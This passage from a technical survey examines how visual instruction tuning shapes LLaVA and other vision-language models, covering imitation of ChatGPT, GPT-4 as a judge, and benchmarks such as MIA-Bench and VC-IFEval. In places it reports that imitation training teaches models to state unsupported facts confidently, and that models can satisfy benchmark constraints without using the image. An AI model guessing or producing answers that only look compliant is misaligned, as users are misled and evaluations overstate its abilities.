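The resources required are probably one reason. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used about 12 times as much computation as its supervised step, though still less than 2% of what GPT-3's pre-training had used. Recruiting, training and paying dozens of people would be harder for a university group than supplying the computation.

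Replacing the contractors with GPT-4 changes the questions as well as the quality of the answers. When the contractors wrote demonstrations for customers' prompts, they had to work out what a stranger wanted, and they skipped prompts that were too unclear. In LLaVA's data, GPT-4 wrote both the question and the answer, so it never had to guess what the questioner meant, and no question was badly phrased by someone in a hurry. LLaVA therefore gets little training on confused requests, whose intent is hard to follow.

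One of LLaVA's mistakes may come from this. Liu and colleagues showed it a photo of a refrigerator containing strawberries and yogurt, but no strawberry yogurt, and asked whether there was any strawberry yogurt inside. LLaVA answered yes. They suggest that it sometimes treats an image as a "bag of patches", recognising the parts but not how they relate.

That is plausible, but the cause may also lie in the training data. InstructGPT tended to go along with questions that had false premises, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect this was because few training prompts contained one. GPT-4's examples probably included too few "no" answers, which could have had the same effect on LLaVA. Both explanations could be true.

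### Judgements at second hand

LLaVA's training included no rankings of its own answers. Human rankings still influenced it indirectly, because it learned from the outputs of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and OpenAI had used reinforcement learning from human feedback on both.

Human feedback on ChatGPT could have influenced LLaVA through Vicuna, the language model LLaVA started from. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), the post that announced the model, describes fine-tuning LLaMA on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared on the website ShareGPT. The loss covered only ChatGPT's side of each conversation, and training the 13-billion-parameter version cost about $300. If OpenAI's contractors had taught ChatGPT to give a certain kind of answer, Vicuna learned to give that kind of answer too.

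OpenAI's training also influenced visual instruction tuning through GPT-4, which wrote the visual examples. What GPT-4 had learned from that training about helpful answers affected the examples it wrote, such as its description of a photograph of people with luggage.

The first route also brought in requests from real users, which LLaVA's visual data lack. People typed the ShareGPT prompts because they wanted something from ChatGPT. They also chose which conversations to post, and probably favoured the ones that went well or were funny. Those choices are a rough kind of human feedback, though neither the requests nor the feedback concerned images.

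LLaVA did not fully go through all three steps, even by proxy. A ranking identifies both a good answer and a worse one, but imitation passes on only examples of good answers. Suppose contractors had always ranked accurate summaries above ones with invented details. ChatGPT would then invent less, and Vicuna would train on mostly accurate answers. But Vicuna would not be trained on the rejected summaries, and its loss would have no term that penalizes invented details.

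Rankings also address the mistakes a model makes, because people rank that model's own answers. ChatGPT's rankings corrected ChatGPT's errors, but no ranking of ChatGPT's text could have covered the portable ladder that LLaVA added to its description of the man ironing on the taxi, because that mistake depends on LLaVA's own image encoder and connector.

### What imitation can transfer

The best evidence comes from Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, who trained text-only models to imitate ChatGPT in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). Their general training set included about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations, and their largest model was the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, so their models are closely related to Vicuna.

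At first the results looked excellent. The untuned models often ignored instructions, while the imitation models stayed on task. Crowd workers compared answers to 255 prompts without knowing which model had written which, and rated about 70% of the imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. LMSYS had seen much the same with Vicuna, which got 92% of ChatGPT's total score from GPT-4 on 80 questions. (In its own words, this was a "fun and non-scientific evaluation".)

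Gudibande and colleagues then measured how closely the answers resembled ChatGPT's in form. For comparison, they also checked how closely a second answer from ChatGPT resembled its first:

| Similarity to a ChatGPT answer | LLaMA | After 150 million tokens of imitation | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Adds a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
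| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |

The imitation model's responses resemble ChatGPT's nearly as much as ChatGPT's responses resemble each other, but the model did not gain ChatGPT's knowledge. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 20 before the general imitation training and 15 after it, while ChatGPT scored 31. In one example, the imitation model explained a reinforcement learning method in a confident, well-organised list that was almost entirely wrong. Workers without expertise could easily miss such errors, and GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends as the workers'.

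This is a mixed result for intent alignment. Doing the requested task, choosing a suitable length and avoiding toxic language all transferred to some degree, and users care about all of them. Truthfulness, which users also want without having to ask, transferred badly. Gudibande and colleagues, following earlier researchers, argue that imitation can even make a model less honest. If the example answers contain facts that the student model hasn't learned, training rewards it for stating facts without a basis, and it learns to guess.

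They expect vision-language models trained on OpenAI outputs, such as LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, to fail in similar ways, but they did not test any. The argument about guessing seems to apply to LLaVA. If GPT-4 mentions a small object because it was in a caption, the loss rewards LLaVA for naming that object even when its encoder can't detect it.

Other parts of the result apply less well to LLaVA. LLaMA had already been trained on a vast amount of text before it was trained to imitate ChatGPT, so a modest training set could add little. Vicuna, however, had never processed an image, so the visual training clearly gave LLaVA a new ability.

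Narrow imitation also worked much better than general imitation. Training on 6,000 generated examples of questions like those in Natural Questions raised the same 13-billion-parameter LLaMA's score from 20 to 27, closing more than half of the gap to ChatGPT. LLaVA's 158,000 examples all concern everyday photographs, so they probably make the model more capable on such images but mostly teach it to imitate its teacher's style on charts or medical scans.

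### Alignment, or the first step towards it?

On one view, LLaVA's training is already a form of alignment. Ouyang and colleagues define alignment only by how a model behaves, so a model that gets better at doing what people ask has become more aligned, even if its developers never used a reward model. Supervised training produced a good part of InstructGPT's improvement. Contractors preferred the model that had only supervised training to GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had a carefully chosen prompt. LIMA's thousand training examples support the same view for text, at least for requests where style matters most.

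Others would say that a developer who stops after supervised training has left out what made InstructGPT distinctive. The main evidence is InstructGPT's 73.4% win rate against the supervised model from step one.

A smaller observation supports this. After one pass over the demonstrations, the supervised model had begun to overfit, and its loss on unseen demonstrations was rising. Yet people liked its answers more after further passes, up to 16, so stopping when the loss began to rise would have produced a model that people liked less.

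However, the 73.4% may partly reflect practice with customers' requests, which a larger set of demonstrations could have provided. Step one used only 1,430 training prompts from customers, while the rankings used 26,584 and the reinforcement learning used 31,144. The test prompts also came from customers. The comparison therefore shows that the whole procedure beats its first step, but not how much of the difference comes from learning from rankings.

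Both views are defensible for LLaVA. "Alignment" is a fair name for what the supervised step tries to do and partly achieves, but InstructGPT's results don't show how well LLaVA is aligned. The figures of 85% and 71% come from a model trained on people's rankings of its answers, and a model that has only imitated demonstrations needs its own evidence. Many developers have since added preference training to vision-language models, which suggests that they too found the supervised step insufficient.

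### Whose intent?

Four groups shaped what InstructGPT learned to treat as a good answer, and Ouyang and colleagues are unusually open about it:

- The contractors mostly spoke English and lived in the United States or Southeast Asia. Of the 19 who answered a survey, about three quarters were under 35. Usually only one of them ranked the answers to a given prompt, so disagreements left little trace in the data.
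- The researchers wrote the guidelines and settled edge cases in a shared chat room. They told contractors to put helpfulness first in the training data but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so they judged the model by different priorities from those it had learned.
- OpenAI's customers supplied most of the prompts for the rankings and all of those for reinforcement learning. They came from a waiting list that had started with OpenAI employees.
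- Some customers were building products for other people, whose interests may differ from theirs. A company might want a chatbot that keeps people on its site for longer than they would like.

The guidelines visibly affected InstructGPT's answers. When a user asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately and listed the relevant factors, although the user presumably wanted to hear that the pumpkin would explode. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged because they had told contractors to reward humility about what one knows.

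None of the questions in LLaVA's visual data came from users. Liu and colleagues chose the kinds of question to include and wrote the seed examples, and GPT-4 generated questions a person might ask about each photograph. GPT-4 had learned what counts as a satisfying answer partly from OpenAI contractors who were judging other tasks. It then graded LLaVA's answers for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. If GPT-4 misjudges how much detail people want, the error affects both the training data and the test, and neither would reveal it.

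Instructions written by people can also differ from what users ask. Seven graduate students in computer science, working with two researchers, wrote the instructions for Vision-FLAN. Xu and colleagues required each instruction to be clear and easy to carry out. This is good practice for a dataset, but much of what people type doesn't meet that standard.

A more direct remedy is to collect requests from users, as OpenAI did. *VisionArena* (2024) presents 230,000 conversations that people had with 38 vision-language models on Chatbot Arena, a public website for trying out and comparing models. The conversations cover 135 languages, and 30,000 of them include a vote for the better of two answers.

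Compared with fine-tuning on LLaVA's 158,000 examples, fine-tuning on conversations from this collection gave scores 17 points higher on MMMU and 46 points higher on WV-Bench, a benchmark meant to reflect human preferences. The gain on MMMU suggests that training on data from real users need not make a model worse at academic tests.

The gain cannot all be credited to the users' prompts, because the answers in *VisionArena* came from models that could see the images, while GPT-4 wrote LLaVA's examples without seeing them. To separate the two effects, someone would have to compare training on users' questions with training on generated ones, using answers from the same model for both.

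## What evidence shows that visual instruction tuning improves adherence to human intent?

The most direct evidence comes from training the same model with and without instruction examples. When Liu and colleagues did this with LLaVA, its score rose from 21.5 without the examples to 85.1 with them. However, GPT-4 wrote the training data, test questions and reference answers, and also graded the results. Other researchers have since asked people to compare answers, or checked answers against each demand in an instruction. Most of their results also suggest that tuning helps, but the size of the gain depends heavily on what they measured.

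### LLaVA with and without its examples

Liu and colleagues took 30 COCO photographs and generated three questions about each, using the pipeline that had produced LLaVA's training data. They scored the answers in three steps:

1. LLaVA answers a question about the photograph.
2. The text-only GPT-4 answers the same question from the photograph's captions and object boxes. This is the reference answer.
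3. GPT-4 receives the question, the captions and boxes, and both answers. It gives each answer one rating from 1 to 10, which covers helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail.

LLaVA's score is its ratings as a percentage of the reference answers' ratings.

| Instruction examples in training | Conversation | Detailed description | Reasoning | All 90 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 158,000 | 83.1 | 75.3 | 96.5 | 85.1 |
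| Descriptions and reasoning | 81.5 | 73.3 | 90.8 | 81.9 |
| Conversations, 5% of descriptions, 10% of reasoning | 81.0 | 68.4 | 91.5 | 80.5 |
| Conversations only | 76.5 | 59.8 | 84.9 | 73.8 |
| None | 22.0 | 24.0 | 18.5 | 21.5 |

Since the lowest rating is 1, a score can't fall to zero. If the reference answers averaged 9 points, for example, the minimum score would be 11, and a score of 21.5 would mean the untuned model averaged about 2 points out of 10.

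The untuned version had completed caption training, and its language model, Vicuna, could already follow text instructions. In LLaVA's design, that skill evidently didn't extend to images until the model trained on instruction examples. It is unclear from the score whether the untuned model misread the pictures or ignored the questions.

Adding roughly 9,000 descriptions and reasoning examples to the conversations raised the score from 73.8 to 80.5. The model trained only on conversations scored lower on conversational questions (76.5) than the one trained without conversations (81.5). Liu and colleagues take the gains from adding other examples as a sign that practice in reasoning also improves conversation. But those examples also have longer answers, and the judge scored answers partly on their detail. With 30 questions of each type, some of the difference may be chance.

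### Harder pictures

The second test has 60 questions about a more varied set of 24 images, including memes, paintings and sketches. A person wrote a very detailed description of each image for the judge.

| Model | Conversation | Detailed description | Reasoning | All 60 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo | 19.3 | 19.0 | 19.1 | 19.1 |
| BLIP-2 | 54.6 | 29.1 | 32.9 | 38.1 |
| LLaVA | 57.3 | 52.5 | 81.7 | 67.3 |

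LLaVA's lead over BLIP-2 comes almost entirely from descriptions and reasoning. On conversational questions it leads by 2.7 points, not much more than the variation between repeated runs. This fits the earlier suspicion that the two models differ in degree rather than in kind. BLIP-2 often gives a usable answer when a short one will do, but falls far behind when the user wants a paragraph. The two models also differ in their backbones, connectors and pre-training, so instruction tuning may not account for the whole gap.

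Liu and colleagues checked how stable the scores were. When GPT-4 graded the same set of LLaVA answers three times, the overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.3. When LLaVA wrote new answers each time, the score for detailed descriptions had a standard deviation of 6.3. GPT-4 therefore graded consistently, though it could still have made the same mistakes each time.

### What the judge could not check

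The judge in both tests works from text, so it can't check anything the text leaves out. For example, Liu and colleagues count LLaVA's "yes" to the question about strawberry yogurt in the refrigerator photograph as a failure, but their description of the photograph lists the flavour of one small cup as unknown. A judge with only that description could not rule out strawberry yogurt.

In *VisIT-Bench*, Bitton, Bansal and colleagues (2023) measured how much a general description can leave out. They gave GPT-4 written descriptions of 150 images and asked it to carry out an instruction about each. GPT-4 succeeded 91% of the time when people had written the description with the instruction in mind, but only 31% of the time with ordinary captions from BLIP-2. LLaVA's first test used only COCO's captions and boxes, but the descriptions in its second test are far richer than BLIP-2's captions, so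 the judge in the second test probably missed much less.

The other weakness is that a single rating covers four qualities. An accurate answer that is too brief and a detailed answer with an error could both get a 6. The ratings mostly reflect whether an answer does the requested task (the first level of adherence) and partly whether it serves what the user wants but did not say (the third). They hardly reflect whether it follows explicit constraints such as a word limit.

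Still, these problems are unlikely to explain most of a gap of more than 60 points. The ablation is strong evidence that instruction tuning made LLaVA attempt the requested tasks, though it only weakly supports the claim that people would find the answers useful.

### What people preferred

Bitton and colleagues drew up 70 kinds of request that a vision-language model should be able to handle, such as gardening tips and home renovation. They adapted 25 of these from existing datasets, and crowdworkers wrote the instructions for the rest.

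The benchmark has 592 queries, each with a description written for that query. If someone asks whether a wheelchair user could get into a shop, the description covers ramps and obstacles. GPT-4 wrote a reference answer from each description, and Bitton and colleagues discarded the queries where workers judged this answer incorrect.

Crowdworkers then compared answers in pairs and chose the better one based on accuracy, helpfulness and detail. They made about 5,000 judgements and could not choose a tie. The table shows how often each model's answer beat the reference on questions about a single image. In a separate comparison, GPT-4 replaced the crowdworkers.

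| Model | Wins according to people | Wins according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Adapter-v2 | 27.4% | 14.1% |
| LLaVA (13 billion parameters) | 26.2% | 18.5% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 15.0% | 15.8% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 14.7% | 3.4% |
| InstructBLIP (13 billion parameters) | 12.4% | 14.1% |
| PandaGPT | 10.5% | 2.7% |

Even the best models usually lost to GPT-4 working from a person's description of the image. These models are from 2023, so the figures are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

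The votes also bear on the dispute about LLaVA's long answers, which InstructBLIP's developers criticised. Bitton and colleagues summarise all the comparisons with Elo ratings, a system from chess. If two models have ratings R_A and R_B, the estimated probability that people prefer A's answer is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

LLaVA's rating was 1,085 and InstructBLIP's was 957, which gives LLaVA a 68% probability of being preferred over InstructBLIP. People in this test preferred LLaVA, which gave long answers, though the instruction to consider detail may have encouraged that preference.

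The votes don't measure how much instruction tuning adds, because all six models are instruction-following models. The closest available before-and-after comparison is between OpenFlamingo and Otter, an instruction-tuned model built from OpenFlamingo, on questions about several images. Otter's rating was 917 and OpenFlamingo's was 893, so people would prefer Otter about 53% of the time. Against the reference, Otter won 3.2% of comparisons and OpenFlamingo won 4.3%. Each rating comes from fewer than 200 comparisons, but the results show no sign of a large benefit from instruction tuning.

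Zhu and colleagues' before-and-after test of MiniGPT-4 is better evidence that tuning helps, because only the training changed. But the test used much simpler requests, and part of the gain came from fixing garbled output.

Public votes have a similar limit. The votes in the VisionArena collection compare finished models that differ in much more than their instruction tuning, so they are more useful for finding out which model people prefer than for identifying the training step responsible.

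### How far to trust a model judge

Collecting human votes is slow and expensive, so most researchers use a model judge. Bitton and colleagues tested their judge, GPT-4, on 690 pairs of answers that five workers had each judged. All five workers agreed on 336 pairs, and GPT-4 chose the same answer on 93% of those. BERTScore, an older measure that compares an answer's wording with a reference answer, matched the workers on 80%. Always choosing the longer answer matched them on 60%, so length alone explains little of what people liked.

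The 93% covers only the clearest cases, a little under half of the total. When five workers split three to two between answers, there is much less human consensus to agree with.

Bitton and colleagues also report that GPT-4 ranked the models in the same order as people did. Their September 2023 leaderboard differs only in that mPLUG-Owl is above LLaMA-Adapter-v2, so a judge like GPT-4 is probably good enough to tell strong models from weak ones.

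GPT-4 is less reliable at judging how large the differences are. It gave four of the six models far fewer wins against the reference than people did. Bitton and colleagues suggest that GPT-4, which had written the references, may favour text that resembles its own.

The voting rules may also contribute. Workers who saw no difference between two answers had to pick one at random, which pushes a low win rate towards 50%. GPT-4 sometimes called a tie anyway.

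Any preference for GPT-4's style probably didn't determine LLaVA's place in this ranking, because people also gave LLaVA the highest Elo rating of the six. LLaVA-Bench has no human votes, so a similar check isn't possible there.

### Requests for something other than an answer

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), a different team from LLaVA's, argue in *MM-Instruct* that training on question-answer pairs and captions leaves models poor at other things people want, including creative writing, summaries and image analysis. When they asked LLaVA-1.5 to write an Instagram post about a photograph of a red car, it described the scene, including the people on the sidewalk, and put four hashtags at the end. The hashtags suggest that the request had some effect, but the text still reads like a caption.

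To fill this gap, they started with 43 instructions and had ChatGPT generate about 50,000 more, which they merged into 293. An open language model then wrote answers from detailed image captions. This gave 234,000 examples, which they added to LLaVA-1.5's original training data to train a new model. They tested it on 33 instructions kept out of training, with three images for each. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, compared its answers with those of LLaVA-1.5, both models having 7 billion parameters, and judged the new model's answer equal or better in 72% of cases.

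This gain is smaller than it sounds, because ties count in the new model's favour. If two equally good models tied 20% of the time, each would be "equal or better" in 60% of cases. The test has only 99 items, and its instructions come from the same pipeline as the training data. On LLaVA's own 60-question test, the 7-billion-parameter model improved only from 63.4 to 65.1, and the 13-billion-parameter model fell from 70.7 to 70.1.

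The claim about missing requests is still plausible, since Vision-FLAN Base had the same weakness. Liu, Huang and colleagues mainly measure the first level of adherence, since the most obvious failure is writing a description when the user asked for a post. Their examples help most with the kinds of requests they contain, which is useful but isn't evidence of a better general grasp of what people want.

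### Four demands in one instruction

Unlike these tests, *MIA-Bench* (Qian, Ye and colleagues, 2024) isolates explicit constraints by splitting each instruction into parts and scoring them separately. It has 400 image-prompt pairs, each with a handwritten instruction. The parts cover what to describe, length, genre, grammar, things to mention or leave out, mathematics, point of view, and reading text in the image. GPT-4o grades each part, and every instruction is worth a maximum of 10 points in total.

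One photograph shows a dog, a person playing a guitar and a car. The instruction tells the model to imagine that it is the dog and to "list 2 objects you can see without moving your head", in bullet points and within 20 words. Four models got these scores:

| Model | Dog's view (4 points) | Two objects (2) | Bullet points (2) | 20 words (2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
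| InternVL-Chat-1.5 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| XComposer2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 |

GPT-4o named a guitar and a car, but the car is behind the man, and the dog would have to turn around to see it. InternVL mentioned three objects, and XComposer2 wrote a sentence instead of bullet points. These three models each got 8 points, although only GPT-4o made a mistake about the picture. LLaVA named a microphone stand and a guitar and got full marks.

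The total therefore combines the first two levels of adherence, which makes it less informative than the separate scores for each kind of demand. If an instruction asks for a description, that part is worth 4 or 6 of the 10 points, so a model can fail every other demand and still get a respectable total.

Qian and colleagues tested 29 models. GPT-4o came first with 88.6, while LLaVA-1.5 with 13 billion parameters scored 63.6 and InstructBLIP scored 38.2. On length limits alone, LLaVA-1.5 scored 70.2 and InstructBLIP 39.6. InstructBLIP's low score on length limits casts some doubt on its developers' claim that it adjusts the length of its answers to what the user wants. Adjusting length to a question is different from obeying a stated limit, but a model that responds to intent should do both.

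Performance on ordinary benchmarks predicted MIA-Bench scores poorly. Qian and colleagues compared six strong models on six other benchmarks, where InternVL-Chat-1.5 ranked second and Claude 3 Opus tied for last. On MIA-Bench, Claude 3 Opus came third and InternVL-Chat-1.5 fifth.

They also checked for bias in the judge. With Claude 3 Opus as the judge, GPT-4o still scored higher than Claude 3 Opus, 89.8 to 85.9. Four different OpenAI judges ranked eight models in almost the same order, although the smallest judge scored most of them several points lower. These results make the ranking more credible, but they show agreement between model judges rather than agreement with people.

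### Five thousand strict instructions

Qian and colleagues then tested whether tuning on such instructions helps. They had GPT-4V write five instructions for each of 1,000 images and answer them, and they cleaned up the instructions somewhat by hand. Of 100 answers checked, 90 met every demand. The team fine-tuned LLaVA-NeXT-13B, an instruction-tuned successor to LLaVA-1.5, on the resulting 5,000 examples.

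| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MIA-Bench, total | 69.2 | 78.9 |
| MIA-Bench, length limits | 69.9 | 86.8 |
| MIA-Bench, description | 86.8 | 86.9 |
| LLaVA's 60-question test | 85.8 | 83.4 |
| MMBench | 70.6 | 68.6 |

The gain is large for so few examples, and much of it comes from following constraints better. The score for describing pictures barely changed.

After the same training, the score on LLaVA's own test fell slightly while the score on the other test rose, although researchers have used both to measure instruction following. A model that keeps its answers short when asked may also write less without a limit, which could lower its score because LLaVA's judge considers detail. The drop is small enough that chance could also explain it.

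The training data closely matched the test. Qian and colleagues used the same five levels of difficulty for both, from basic to complex, and prompted GPT-4V to write instructions that would test strict adherence. The result shows that these kinds of constraints are easy to teach, but it provides less evidence about how well the skill transfers to other constraints.

Mixing in LLaVA's original instruction examples left the total at 78.9 but cut the score for length limits from 86.8 to 74.7. The total is puzzling because the scores for genre and for things to mention also fell by 8 to 15 points. Still, the length result fits the Vision-FLAN finding that the model picked up the length of its training answers.

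MIA-Bench gives instructions one at a time, but people often add demands during a conversation. *MMMT-IF* (2024) tests this with conversations about images in which instructions accumulate over several turns. A program checks whether each instruction was followed, so the scores don't depend on a judge. Gemini 1.5 Pro followed a clearly smaller share of the instructions on turns where many applied. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also declined, though less consistently. The models' main difficulty was finding the instructions scattered through the conversation, rather than following them once found. This difficulty still belongs to the second level of adherence, but tests with a single instruction can't detect it.

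### Passing a test without the picture

A program can check for exactly three paragraphs without any access to the image, and a model can write three paragraphs without it too. The check depends only on the answer:

pass = c(answer)

If the instruction is to describe only the objects in the upper right of the picture, the check also needs the image:

pass = c(answer, image)

A test made mostly of constraints that a model can satisfy without using the image measures how well the backbone LLM follows text instructions. A vision-language model can score highly on such a test with answers that have nothing to do with the image.

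*Empowering Reliable Visual-Centric Instruction Following in MLLMs* (He, Ju and colleagues, 2026) shows this with an item from MM-IFEval, a benchmark that Ding and colleagues introduced in 2025. The instruction asks the model to imagine that it took the photograph and to explain why. It also asks for a short title, two main points with a bulleted list under each, exactly three paragraphs, a closing summary, and the style of a personal journal.

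When He et al. withheld the photograph from the model, it still wrote a journal entry about a moment of stillness on a busy street. The entry has a title, three paragraphs and a summary, and it could describe almost any photograph.

He and colleagues conclude that the answer fully satisfies the text constraints, but the printed answer has no bulleted lists, so a strict grader would mark it down. This doesn't undermine their point about the missing image, but it shows how easily readers can overlook an unmet constraint in a fluent answer.

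MM-IFEval also has items that depend on the picture, and current open models do worse on them. Xiao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *MM-IFEval-Pro*, report scores for two models with 8 billion parameters:

| Model | MIA-Bench | MM-IFEval, constraints on the text | MM-IFEval, questions about the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.9 | 61.3 | 51 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 82.1 | 51.6 | 34 |

Both MIA-Bench scores are close to the 84.5 that Claude 3 Opus scored in 2024, so small open models have largely caught up with that generation. MM-IFEval is now more useful for distinguishing good models because MIA-Bench doesn't leave much room for improvement. Neither set of scores shows whether these models follow instructions as well as their backbone LLMs do on text alone.

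### Comparing answers with and without the image

VC-IFEval, a benchmark by He and colleagues, measures how much the image contributes. It has 300 items, each with an image, a task and several constraints that refer to the image. Models generated the items and people resolved ambiguities. Some of the ten kinds of constraint concern visible features, such as positions, colours and counts, and others require inference, such as how the scene would change at night.

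The model being tested answers each item twice, once with the image and once without. GPT-4o then makes two judgements:

- CFA, the constraint-following accuracy, measures whether the answer written with the image satisfies the constraints.
- IIS, the image influence score, measures whether that answer satisfies them better than the answer written without the image.

The final score for N items is

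S = (1 / 2N) · ∑ᵢ (CFAᵢ + IISᵢ)

Suppose a model satisfies the constraints on 180 of the 300 items, and its answer with the image is better on 210. Then S = (180 + 210) / 600 = 65%. For comparison, He and colleagues report 67.3% for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a leading open model.

Because the formula adds the two parts, a model can get half the credit for an answer that meets the constraints without using the image. Very different models can also get the same score. One could meet the constraints on 80% of items but use the image on only 40%, another could do the reverse, and both would score 60%. Multiplying the two parts for each item would give credit only when an answer succeeds on both. He and colleagues report only the combined score in their main results, so readers can't tell which part improved.

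VC-IFEval measures the first two levels of adherence and the accuracy part of the third, but it doesn't test whether the answer is useful to the person who asked. Many of its "constraints" are additional tasks, such as analysing the mood of a scene.

He and colleagues checked GPT-4o's verdicts against people's on 400 items from their training data. People agreed with GPT-4o 90% of the time when it flagged a constraint violation, and 92% of the time on whether the image had improved an answer. The 90% figure covers only violations that GPT-4o flagged, so it doesn't measure how many GPT-4o missed. Verdicts from an open judge, Qwen2.5-VL, matched GPT-4o's direct judgements 86% of the time.

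### Training on visual constraints

The same pipeline produced two training sets of 10,000 examples. Qwen2.5-VL-32B generated the answers for the supervised set. The preference set pairs each of these answers with a worse one, generated after some of the constraints were removed or the image was altered. He and colleagues trained on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one without a separate reward model.

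| Model and training | VC-IFEval | MM-IFEval | IFEval (text only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.3 | 54.3 | 69.4 |
| + supervised set | 63.0 | 55.0 | 69.6 |
| + preference set | 66.1 | 55.8 | 70.1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 50.1 | 50.2 | 51.8 |
| + supervised set | 53.3 | 50.9 | 53.3 |
| + preference set | 60.2 | 52.1 | 54.0 |

IFEval tests how well models follow text instructions whose constraints a program can check. Every average in the table rose, but the gains outside VC-IFEval are at most 2.2 points. Following visual constraints may be a partly separate skill. The training and test items also came from the same pipeline, a problem LLaVA's first test had three years earlier.

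Ding et al. used a pipeline called MM-IFEngine to generate the training data they released with MM-IFEval. He et al. trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on this data and tested it on VC-IFEval. The supervised examples raised the score from 57.3 to 60.1, and the preference examples raised it to 61.2. These gains are smaller than those from He et al.'s own data, but they are arguably better evidence that the skill transfers, because the examples were made for a different benchmark.

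Both starting models were already instruction-tuned, so the comparison shows that targeted examples improve such a model, but it can't show how much the earlier tuning contributed.

The supervised data has flaws of its own. Two annotators checked 200 examples and found 84% of the answers valid, counting an answer as valid if it satisfied at least 83% of its constraints, or five out of six. In one printed example, the instruction asks for a description of a conference room but already mentions the long table, the black chairs, their symmetrical arrangement, the dark carpet and the large windows, so a model could write most of the description without the photograph.

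The example answer does poorly on the parts that require looking at the photograph. When asked to count the chairs and interpret the screen, it gives "at least 16" and describes the screen's content as not entirely clear. Caution may be right if the image is blurred, but the loss rewards the model for repeating these vague answers along with the rest.

He and colleagues also varied how they made the worse answer in each preference pair. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, removing all the constraints before generating that answer gave a VC-IFEval score of 68.8, slightly above the 67.3 of the larger model that wrote the better answers. Generating the worse answer without the image gave only 59.3, 2.0 above the original model.

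Pairs that contrast answers with and without the image helped least. This is surprising because they should have taught the model to use the image, which the benchmark was designed to reward. Perhaps the judge rewards an answer mainly for addressing every demand and checks less carefully whether its claims about the image are true. The separate CFA and IIS scores would help settle this.

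## When does visual instruction tuning make a model follow instructions less well?

Most vision-language models start from a backbone LLM that can already follow text instructions. Visual instruction tuning usually changes the backbone's parameters, so it can damage that skill while extending it to images. Shiono, Miyawaki and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models*, found that the models they tuned on LLaVA's examples followed instructions about the form of an answer less well than the backbones had on their own. The images are probably not the main cause, because similar training on text alone also weakened this ability.

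### Two backbones, four small training sets

Shiono and colleagues kept LLaVA-1.5's design but replaced its backbone with Llama 2-Chat 7B or Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Meta had already tuned both to follow instructions.

To make the training data, they had GPT-4V caption 5,000 COCO photographs. They took 100 format instructions from IFEval, such as writing only in lowercase or including certain words. GPT-4 then wrote questions and answers that obeyed a format instruction, and a second answer to each question that took no account of it. This gave four training sets of 5,000 examples:

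| | Format instruction included | No format instruction |
|---|---|---|
| With the photograph | FOVIT | NoFOVIT |
| With a caption instead | FOIT | NoFOIT |

Shiono and colleagues used the caption sets to train only the backbone, without images, which helps separate the effect of the format instructions from that of the images. They also trained models on LLaVA's original instruction examples, in which they found no explicit format instructions.

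In a manual check of 100 FOVIT examples, the question and answer fitted the photograph in 95%, but the answer followed the format instruction in only 83%. About one example in six therefore trains the model to disobey the format instruction.

The test contains no images. It uses nine text classification datasets, with tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive or whether two questions mean the same thing. The prompt defines two labels and tells the model to output one of them. There are three versions of each task:

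- **Natural labels:** a positive review should get the label "positive".
- **Neutral labels:** a positive review should get "foo" and a negative one "bar".
- **Reversed labels:** a positive review should get "negative".

A model that relies on the usual meaning of the words can do well with natural labels but will fail with reversed ones. The test has about 89,000 items, and the overall score weights the three versions equally.

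### A correct answer that scores 0.4

The main score is F1, which measures the overlap between the words of the model's answer and those of the expected answer:

precision = shared words / words in the model's answer

recall = shared words / words in the expected answer

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the expected answer is "positive" and the model writes "the movie review is positive". The scoring program drops punctuation and a few words such as "the", which leaves four words, one of them shared. Precision is 1/4 and recall is 1, so F1 is 2 × 0.25 × 1 / 1.25 = 0.4. The model classified the review correctly but loses more than half the credit because of its extra words.

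Strict scoring seems fair for at least one of the prompts, which says "You are only allowed to output 'positive' or 'negative'." Llama 2 without further tuning answered "positive" and earned the full score. After training on LLaVA's examples, it wrote "The sentiment of the movie review is positive", which gives an F1 of about 0.29. By the levels of adherence described earlier, the tuned model did the task but broke an explicit constraint.

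A wrong label also lowers F1, so a low average doesn't show which error the model made. Recall helps a little because extra words don't lower it, but an answer that mentions both labels also gets full recall.

### Lower scores, even without pictures

Tuning on LLaVA's examples clearly lowered F1. The smaller training sets generally lowered it too. The only exception Shiono and colleagues name is Llama 2 trained on captions with format instructions. Models trained with format instructions did better than those trained without them, whether the examples contained photographs or captions.

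The caption results matter most for identifying the cause, because they show that five thousand text examples without format instructions were enough to make a backbone worse at following such instructions. Adding images therefore can't be the whole explanation.

The team then added the 5,000 FOVIT examples to LLaVA's data, where they made up about 3% of the mix. F1 rose for both backbones, and Shiono and colleagues conclude that even this small share substantially reduces the damage. They also report recall and the score on LLaVA's own 60-question test:

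| Backbone and training data | Recall (%) | LLaVA's 60-question test |
|---|---|---|
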